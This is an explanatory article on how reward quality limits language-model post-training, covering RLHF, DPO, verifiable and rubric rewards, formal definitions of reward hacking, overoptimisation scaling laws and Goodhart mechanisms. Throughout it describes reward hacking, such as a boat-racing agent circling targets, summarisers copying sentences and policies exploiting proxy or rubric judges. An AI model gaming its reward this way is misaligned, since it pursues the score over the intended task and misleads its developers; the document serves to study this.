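# How reward quality limits training with learned, implicit and verifiable rewards

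## What kinds of reward are used to train language models?

A large language model first learns to predict text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues whatever text it is given. Developers then train the model further, which they call post-training. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, names George W. Bush and then continues with stray facts and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops.

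Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a network or a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Training raises whatever the reward measures, even if that isn't exactly what the developers wanted. Researchers disagree about how far this limits the finished model and whether a different kind of reward would lift the limit.

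### Policies, proxies and drift

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy. For a prompt x, the policy π gives each possible response y a probability π(y|x). Developers keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference policy π₀, and measure how far the trained policy has moved from it.

The true reward is how good a response is by the standard the developers care about. For most requests, nobody can compute it. No formula can score how clear and helpful an explanation of opportunity cost is, for example. Developers therefore train the model on a proxy reward, a computable score that tends to rise and fall with the true reward on familiar cases.

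The usual measure of drift is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over responses y drawn from π

It is zero when the two policies agree exactly, and it grows as the trained policy comes to favour responses that the reference policy would hardly ever give. The standard objective in training against a learned score is to maximise

average proxy reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

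where β is a number that the developers choose. Suppose that a garbled string of 20 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) happens to earn a proxy reward of 5, while sensible answers that the reference policy already gives often earn 2. Suppose also that the reference policy gives the garbled string a probability of e^−60. A policy that always produced the string would pay a penalty of 60β. With β at 0.1 it nets 5 − 6 = −1, and the sensible answers win. With β at 0.01 it nets 4.4, and the garble wins.

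Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, some of the earliest work of this kind on language models, used this penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range where the proxy reward was still valid. In their tasks on writing style, labellers judged only the style, so the penalty, rather than the reward, kept the text coherent and on topic.

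### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took its modern form in work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained a network to predict the answers. The network's output served as the reward. They asked for comparisons because people gave more consistent comparisons than absolute scores.

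*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the three-step recipe that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT and that later work treated as standard.

1. Labellers demonstrate good answers, and the pretrained model GPT-3 learns to imitate them. The dataset has about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the reference policy.
2. Labellers rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. A network of 6 billion parameters, the reward model, learns to output one number per response that predicts these choices.
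3. The policy answers 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels. The reward model scores each complete response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy, with the KL penalty applied at every token.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects comparisons to scores in the second step. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

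If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the formula predicts that 73 labellers in 100 will choose A. If the difference were 3.0 instead of 1.0, it would predict 95 in 100. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient on the scores is almost three times as large. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

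The choices behind these scores are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers, drawn from a team of about 40 contractors, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair of responses were equally hard to judge and the labellers chose independently, each would have picked the more popular response about 84% of the time.

A learned reward is thus a proxy for the contractors' choices, which are themselves a proxy for what users need. The summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues show the gap between those choices and users' needs. After training on 60,000 comparisons, their models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, possibly because some labellers checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences.

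### Implicit, verifiable and rubric rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the policy's own probabilities to give each response an implicit reward, β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], which rises as the response becomes more probable relative to the reference policy π₀. Training widens the gap in this reward between the preferred and the rejected response in each pair. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe DPO as stable and efficient, but limited in that it relies on fixed pairs and does not adapt as the model's behaviour changes.

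A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the policy's output. If the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20, the policy writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and the program extracts the answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 or 0. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the policy writes code, and the program runs it on cases with known results. Both examples come from Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*. Lambert was on the team that coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). The team first planned to call the rewards "ground truth", but many tasks have no single right answer, only a test that any right answer should pass.

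A rubric reward comes from a language model that grades the response against written criteria. It can cover qualities that no program can check, such as whether an essay deals with the main objection to its argument. The criteria are explicit, but a trained network still has to judge whether a response meets them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rubric grading among the settings where a policy can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

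Developers combine these rewards. Lambert describes how Tülu 3 was trained with instruction tuning, then on about a million preference pairs, then with RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and learned reward models for general requests.

### Learned, frozen and correct are separate matters

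Whether a reward is learned or programmed does not determine whether it changes during training or whether it measures the right thing. A programmed reward, for example, can stay fixed throughout training and still measure the wrong thing.

A learned reward can be frozen or updated while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues normally kept collecting comparisons during training. When they used only comparisons from the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally over and over. Ziegler and colleagues ran a similar test on text. On one summarisation task, labellers preferred the policy trained with the updated reward model 71% of the time, while on the style tasks the two versions did about equally well. Updating helps when the policy behaves in ways that the original comparisons did not cover.

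A programmed reward does not become outdated in this way, but it can be wrong from the start. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress around it. They assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

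That score was a bad measure of racing, even though it involved no learned network, its rules never changed, and the game counted every hit correctly. DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as one of reward shaping, the practice of giving a learner some reward on the way to the goal, because the points for targets changed which policy was optimal. A stronger optimiser would therefore have circled more efficiently instead of returning the boat to the course.

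### When a proxy can be exploited

The boat is a case of reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under one reward function and J₂(π) for its average under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

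J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, a move from one policy to the other counts as an improvement by the proxy and a loss by the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 under both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse behavior higher.

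This is an instance of their main theorem, which applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning one where every small change to the probabilities gives another policy in the set. Two rewards are unhackable over such a set only if one of them is constant or both rank all the policies identically. For a single prompt, the average reward is the sum of π(y|x) · r(x, y) over all responses, which is linear in the probabilities. So if neither reward is constant, some small shift of probability between responses raises one average and lowers the other, unless the proxy equals the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Considering only policies that are already close to optimal does not rule out hacking, since the set of such policies also contains an open region.

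Finite sets of policies are an exception, because they do have a usable proxy other than the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the main theorem from a more general argument and adds a small missing condition to the result for finite sets. Language models fit neither case neatly. A model has infinitely many possible parameter settings, but with a fixed number of parameters it cannot produce every nearby distribution over all possible texts. Skalse and colleagues do not resolve all such intermediate cases, but they still judge learned rewards to be "almost certainly hackable".

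A hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice, because the theorem establishes only that a bad policy change exists, and training may never make it. The definition also counts harmless cases, such as an elaborate behaviour with high true reward and low proxy reward that training on the proxy would never come across. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore call the condition for unhackability too restrictive, because almost no real proxy could meet it. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and they define hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this looser definition. It suits practice better, but it does not count a policy as hacked if the policy improves greatly and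 then loses half of that improvement to further training.

### A weak and a strong claim

The idea that reward quality limits training has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that, with a poor reward, more optimisation past some point cannot improve the policy and may damage it. The strong form is that the reward model limits training more than the training data, the algorithm or the starting model does, and that using a reward a program can check removes this limit.

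In *Over Optimization*, Lambert writes that over-optimisation is unavoidable in RLHF because the reward signal comes from a learned model. For mathematics and code, Lambert writes, most developers do without a reward model, and training is robust to over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues reject this distinction. They consider a checkable reward another imperfect proxy, because a program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. The boat race example partly supports their view, though a game's scoring system is a much looser proxy for racing than an answer match is for arithmetic.

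Even the weak form needs care over the word "poor", because a reward can evidently be less exact than the true one and still train better policies. In the simulated robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons trained slightly better policies than the true reward did. They suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

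## How far can a learned reward model be optimised before quality falls?

To find the point where further optimisation starts to do harm, researchers need the true reward for at least a sample of responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI team tried to get this from people. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reward model but different KL penalties, so some policies stayed close to the reference policy and others moved far away. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

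Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the reward model's scores kept rising but the labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Researchers call this overoptimisation, which means training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

The team saw the same pattern with ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, but quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only to imitate people. For summaries from policies trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. A proxy's accuracy therefore depends partly on which model produced the responses it scores.

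### An experiment with a model in place of the judges

Each point on such a curve requires many human judgements, so the 2020 team could draw it only roughly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

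The gold model is deliberately larger than every proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same design, explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and that the difference in size imitates this.

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without any KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters alone. The reference policy writes n responses to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. A larger n means stronger selection, and the output drifts further from what the reference policy usually writes. Gao and colleagues computed this drift with a standard formula:

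KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so KL is measured in nats. The drift is zero at n = 1 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model is evidently a proxy too. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

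### The two curves

Gao and colleagues wrote the average gain in true reward over the reference policy as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted their results:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast the true reward grows at first, and b sets how fast that growth slows. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

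The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve has slope a − b − b·log d, so it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·e^(a/b − 1). Its gain falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times the peak distance. Since KL is the square of d, the gain reaches zero at 4 times the KL of the peak for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

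Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. These values are invented, but the shape is typical.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With 16 samples, the gain is 90% of the maximum, which is reached at 147 samples. Going from 147 samples to 60,000 takes about 400 times as much computation and loses a third of the gain.

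The last two rows match a test by Gao and colleagues. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right, but Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. Rafailov and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in DPO.

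Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the drift formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence, not the exact value. If a policy can give only two responses, each half the time, the true KL of best-of-n never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n, without limit. The formula is close when each response is so improbable that n samples hardly ever contain a repeat, as with long free text. It overstates the drift on prompts with a few likely answers. This does not affect the peak at n = 147 in the example, because any curve fitted with the formula is in effect a curve in n.

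### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better as proxies. With the training data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's parameter count, and b fell as the model grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted all sizes, so a larger reward model helped only by delaying the fall in quality.

More data also helped, but less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing, whatever their size. A model that guesses at random has a test loss of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and training on the same 2,000 four times lowered it to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so the models needed new comparisons rather than more training steps.

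Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a better level and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This goes against the intuition that a more capable policy finds a reward model's weaknesses sooner, but all the models were from the GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues advise against extrapolating to policies that could manipulate the reward deliberately.

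In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies that had drifted the same distance had the same gold reward whether or not training used a KL penalty. The penalty only made the drift level off sooner, so it acted like early stopping. Lambert, however, says a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, though training may take more steps to get there. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, so even their runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

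They also found that KL is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. A limit of 4 nats might therefore suit best-of-n but stop PPO far too early.

### Why noise alone does not produce a fall

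Overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. Two of them, regressional and extremal, explain most of the curves above.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably not the best player, because much of what makes a good player has nothing to do with height. Still, picking by height beats picking at random. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest version, in which the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. The expected true reward of a response with proxy score s is then

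average true reward + (s − average proxy score) × V/(V + N)

where V is the variance of the true reward and N the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward. If the noise has nine times the variance, it brings a tenth. The fraction is never negative, so noise of this kind makes progress slower and can't turn it into a loss. Something else must cause the fall.

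One possible cause of the fall in quality is heavy-tailed error in the reward model, meaning that extreme errors are more common than under any exponential distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy (here, the learned reward) and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. The effect is very weak when errors are normally distributed.

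Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) proved that a KL penalty gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors. Take a policy that behaves like the reference policy, except that with probability c/t it gives a response whose proxy score is above t. These responses add about c to the average proxy reward. As t grows, they become so rare that the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but they still add about c. Since c can be any size, a policy can have arbitrarily high proxy reward while being almost indistinguishable from the reference policy and no better than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

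Heavy tails probably don't explain the results of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one of them on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for token strings with extreme scores. A policy that used their best string 1% of the time would drift by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Also, even heavy-tailed independent errors can at worst return the true reward to its starting level, while the curves fitted by Gao and colleagues eventually fall below it.

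That leaves errors that depend on the response, which Kwa and colleagues also use to explain the fall in quality. One of their examples shows that a little dependence is enough. The true reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is exactly right for responses whose true reward is above 1 or below −1. In between, it adds normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Keeping only responses with a proxy score above 1 gives an average true reward of about 0.74. Keeping only those above 4 gives about 0.32, because very few responses have a true reward that high and nearly all the top scores come from mediocre responses with large positive noise.

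Real reward models often make systematic errors, which can lead to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation takes the policy into a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length, even beyond what any labeller would want. They attribute most of the fall in quality, and so the coefficient b, to such errors. They interpret the coefficient a partly as a measure of noise, because noise makes the true reward grow more slowly than the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's other two mechanisms are causal Goodhart, in which the proxy rewards something that merely accompanies quality, and adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy manipulates the proxy.

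Even rare errors in a reward model can lower quality under optimisation. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is bad but has the highest proxy score. The reward model looks nearly perfect on ordinary samples, but best-of-100 picks the bad response 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 picks it 63% of the time. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, built a proxy that matched the true reward on 95% of 60,000 responses and reversed the order only among the top-scoring 5%. With this proxy, the true reward rose and then fell as the number of samples, n, grew. They also point out that in other cases the true reward can keep rising, fall from the start, or fall first and then recover.

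Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold, even if the reward model's average error on the reference policy's own responses is small. They saw this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose with n at first and then declined when a learned reward model chose among the answers. The true reward was whether the answer was correct, so the decline can't be an artefact of using one network to judge another.

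### How much reward can the preference data support?

The formulas of Gao and colleagues describe how the true reward changes with drift for a given reward model, but not how it changes with the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit that includes both variables.

In their model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p, so p measures how far comparisons made for one prompt are useful for others. The dataset contains M comparisons, and whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about the rewards. A policy may use the dataset in any way it likes but may drift by at most K nats from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain in true reward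 then satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If that is K, the policy has not moved far enough to use the information in the data. If it is the logarithm, further drift cannot increase the true reward.

The proof treats the two terms separately. For the drift term, it starts from the reference policy, whose choices are independent of the rewards, so that the reward it earns varies around the mean like a normal variable with standard deviation σ. A general inequality from information theory limits how far an average can move when the distribution changes by K nats. Here it gives, for every positive number t,

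gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved a limit of this form for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The limit applies to every algorithm, so the gains of both PPO and best-of-n grow at most like the square root of KL.

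The second term, the data term, comes from counting the responses in the dataset. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average no more than 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one brings an expected gain of zero. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best suitable response in the dataset. The highest of N independent normal values is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Setting N = 1 + 2pM, where the 1 counts the option of choosing an unknown response, gives the data term. The argument would hold even if the dataset included the true reward of every response in it, so better labels or a better reward model cannot raise this limit.

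Because of the logarithm, additional data raises the ceiling only slightly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, raises the ceiling from 4.45σ to 5.39σ, or about 21%. Doubling the 4.45σ ceiling would take around 80 quadrillion comparisons. More data helps somewhat more if comparisons carry over poorly between prompts. With p = 0.01, the same hundredfold increase raises the ceiling by 37%.

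Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the limit. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses gives a complete ranking of them. A policy that draws a random group of about e^K suitable responses from this ranked set and picks the best one stays within the drift budget. For large budgets, its gain is close to σ√(2 · min[K, log(p√(2M))]). Since the logarithm of √M is half that of M, this gain is below the upper limit by a factor of at most about 1.4. The same holds when the labels have Bradley–Terry noise, provided there are enough comparisons.

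Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Their theorems support the first reason better than the second. Their proof uses the average true reward of each response, given the data, as the proxy. With that proxy, the limit stays flat once K is large enough, and the true reward does not fall. *Embedded Agency* similarly remarks, about the basketball case, that Bayesian reasoning is enough to deal with noise. True reward falls with trained reward models because they do not compute the average true reward given the data. They give confident scores to responses unlike any in their training data, where the ideal proxy would return the mean.

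### Testing the effect of data

Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a larger version of the 2022 experiment. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the gold scores, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They enlarged the training set by adding new prompts, each with 300 comparisons. They then measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses each.

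The peak grew in line with √(log M). With error-free labels, this curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R²) between proxies trained on different amounts of data. With noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold model's ranking, it explained about 95% to 96%. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, growth in proportion to M explained only 57% of the variation, and growth in proportion to √M explained 80%.

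The evidence for the square root is weaker than for the logarithm. For the same proxy, plain log M scored 99.0% against 99.2% for √(log M), and with noisy labels log M was slightly ahead. The square root fit clearly better only for the two larger proxies with error-free labels. The fits also treated the curve's height and steepness as free parameters, so they test its shape but not the predicted ceiling.

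Real rewards did not quite follow the normal distribution that the theory assumes. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores had longer low tails than high tails. The curve still fitted, which suggests that the exact distribution matters little over this range.

Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and policy tilting, but not reinforcement learning. Policy tilting reweights a fixed set of sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy scores. This approximates the policy that maximises the usual objective with a KL penalty, but PPO may not find that policy, and PPO can produce responses outside the 8,192 samples. The gold scores also came from a network, so the results do not measure the gap between what labellers choose and what users need.

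The assumption furthest from practice is that nobody uses knowledge of the rewards to choose the pairs. A team that collects new comparisons on the responses of a partly trained policy is already drawing its pairs from better responses, so the limit as proved does not apply. Aouad and colleagues leave that case open. Gao and colleagues had used their own formula to estimate that dividing a training run into k equal stretches of d, and retraining the reward model before each one, raises the final gain by b · d · log k.

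## Which properties of a reward model limit the result?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark score, because a full training run for every candidate would be slow and expensive. Most benchmarks measure ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. Choosing this way assumes that a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with that assumption, since their larger reward models were better proxies, but in several later experiments the more accurate model trained the worse policy.

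### Accuracy and spread

For a prompt x, let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for a response y, and r*(x, y) the true reward. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs (y, y′) for which

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) has the same sign as r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)

A reward model's accuracy measures how often it scores the better of two answers higher, regardless of the margin. A model that scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50 is as accurate on that pair as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Accuracy also depends on which models wrote the responses. Benchmarks collect responses from many models, while during training the reward model scores only what the policy writes.

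Reward variance measures how widely a reward spreads its scores over the responses that a policy is likely to give to one prompt:

V = average of [r(x, y) − m]² over responses y drawn from π

where m is the average score of the policy's responses to x. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently. A very high score for a response that the policy almost never gives adds next to nothing to V.

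Suppose that a policy gives one of three responses to a prompt, and that two reward models score them as follows.

| Response | Probability | True reward | Flat model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Fair | 40% | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Excellent | 10% | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

The flat model ranks all three pairs correctly, but its scores have a variance of only 0.000044, compared with 0.08 for the wide model, which gets one pair wrong. Reinforcement learning makes a response more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the average. Under the flat model, no score is more than 0.014 from the average, so the policy hardly changes. If the policy has one adjustable number per response and training uses no KL penalty, the wide model at first raises the average true reward about 15 times as fast as the flat model does.

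The wide model misranks two responses that the policy will stop producing anyway. If it had scored the fair response above the excellent one, the policy would have ended up producing the fair one. Ranking accuracy counts both mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that weight each wrong ranking by the harm it does in training. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually correlated better with the results of RLHF than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

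### Why a flat reward slows training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a lower limit on training time. They modelled training as a continuous process, the limit of very small steps, and asked how long it takes to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount. The time is at least of order

V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold lower variance therefore raises the bound tenfold. The bound also depends on the KL penalty, the maximum length of a response and the network itself, but not on the reward model's accuracy. For a policy with one adjustable number per response, as in the example above, their proofs give a stronger bound of order V^(−1/2), which rises about 32-fold.

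Earlier work had shown that the gradient almost vanishes when the reward variance is low. Training could still be fast if the gradient grew quickly once the policy had moved a little. But Razin and colleagues showed that the higher derivatives are also small, so the policy takes a long time to leave the flat region.

If a reward model's scores for different responses are equally close together on every prompt, developers can easily fix this by rescaling, since multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred. Rescaling does not help much if the scores are close together on some prompts and far apart on others, because a factor large enough for the first group could make training unstable on the second. In theory, a method called natural policy gradient corrects for low variance, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the model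 being trained.

A second theorem shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine how quickly a reward model improves a policy. For any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given gain, while an almost completely inaccurate one can produce it quickly. The inaccurate model gives one good response a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. It needs time at most of order 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the good response. This example is artificial, and Razin and colleagues stress that accurate models are not inherently slow. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models produce the gain quickly and others slowly.

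A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, however close together its scores are, so the theorem does not extend to that method.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a problem has two excellent solutions, one by algebra and one by geometry, and a reward model gives a high score only to the algebraic one. A policy that sometimes tries algebra will learn quickly from this reward model, but a policy that only tries geometry gets the same low score for everything it writes and learns almost nothing. A reward model that favours geometry reverses the outcome. Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this in which all the policies start with the same average true reward, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

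### When a proxy trained faster than the true reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the true reward. They used it to relabel 33,135 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and trained five proxy reward models on them. The proxies differed in how many of the training prompts had on-policy responses, meaning ones sampled from the policy itself. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which shrank the gaps between scores for the same prompt without changing their order.

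The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. Training used RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, and ran for six epochs as the software counts them. This amounted to three passes over 8,284 prompts, with two responses per prompt in each pass, or about 50,000 scored responses.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
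|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half on-policy data | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, no on-policy data | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, flattened on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

All these rewards are scaled to a total variance of 1 over prompts and responses. A value of 0.256 therefore means that only about a quarter of the true reward's variance is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, which a policy cannot choose. For the proxy trained entirely on the policy's own responses, the useful share, between responses to the same prompt, was 63%.

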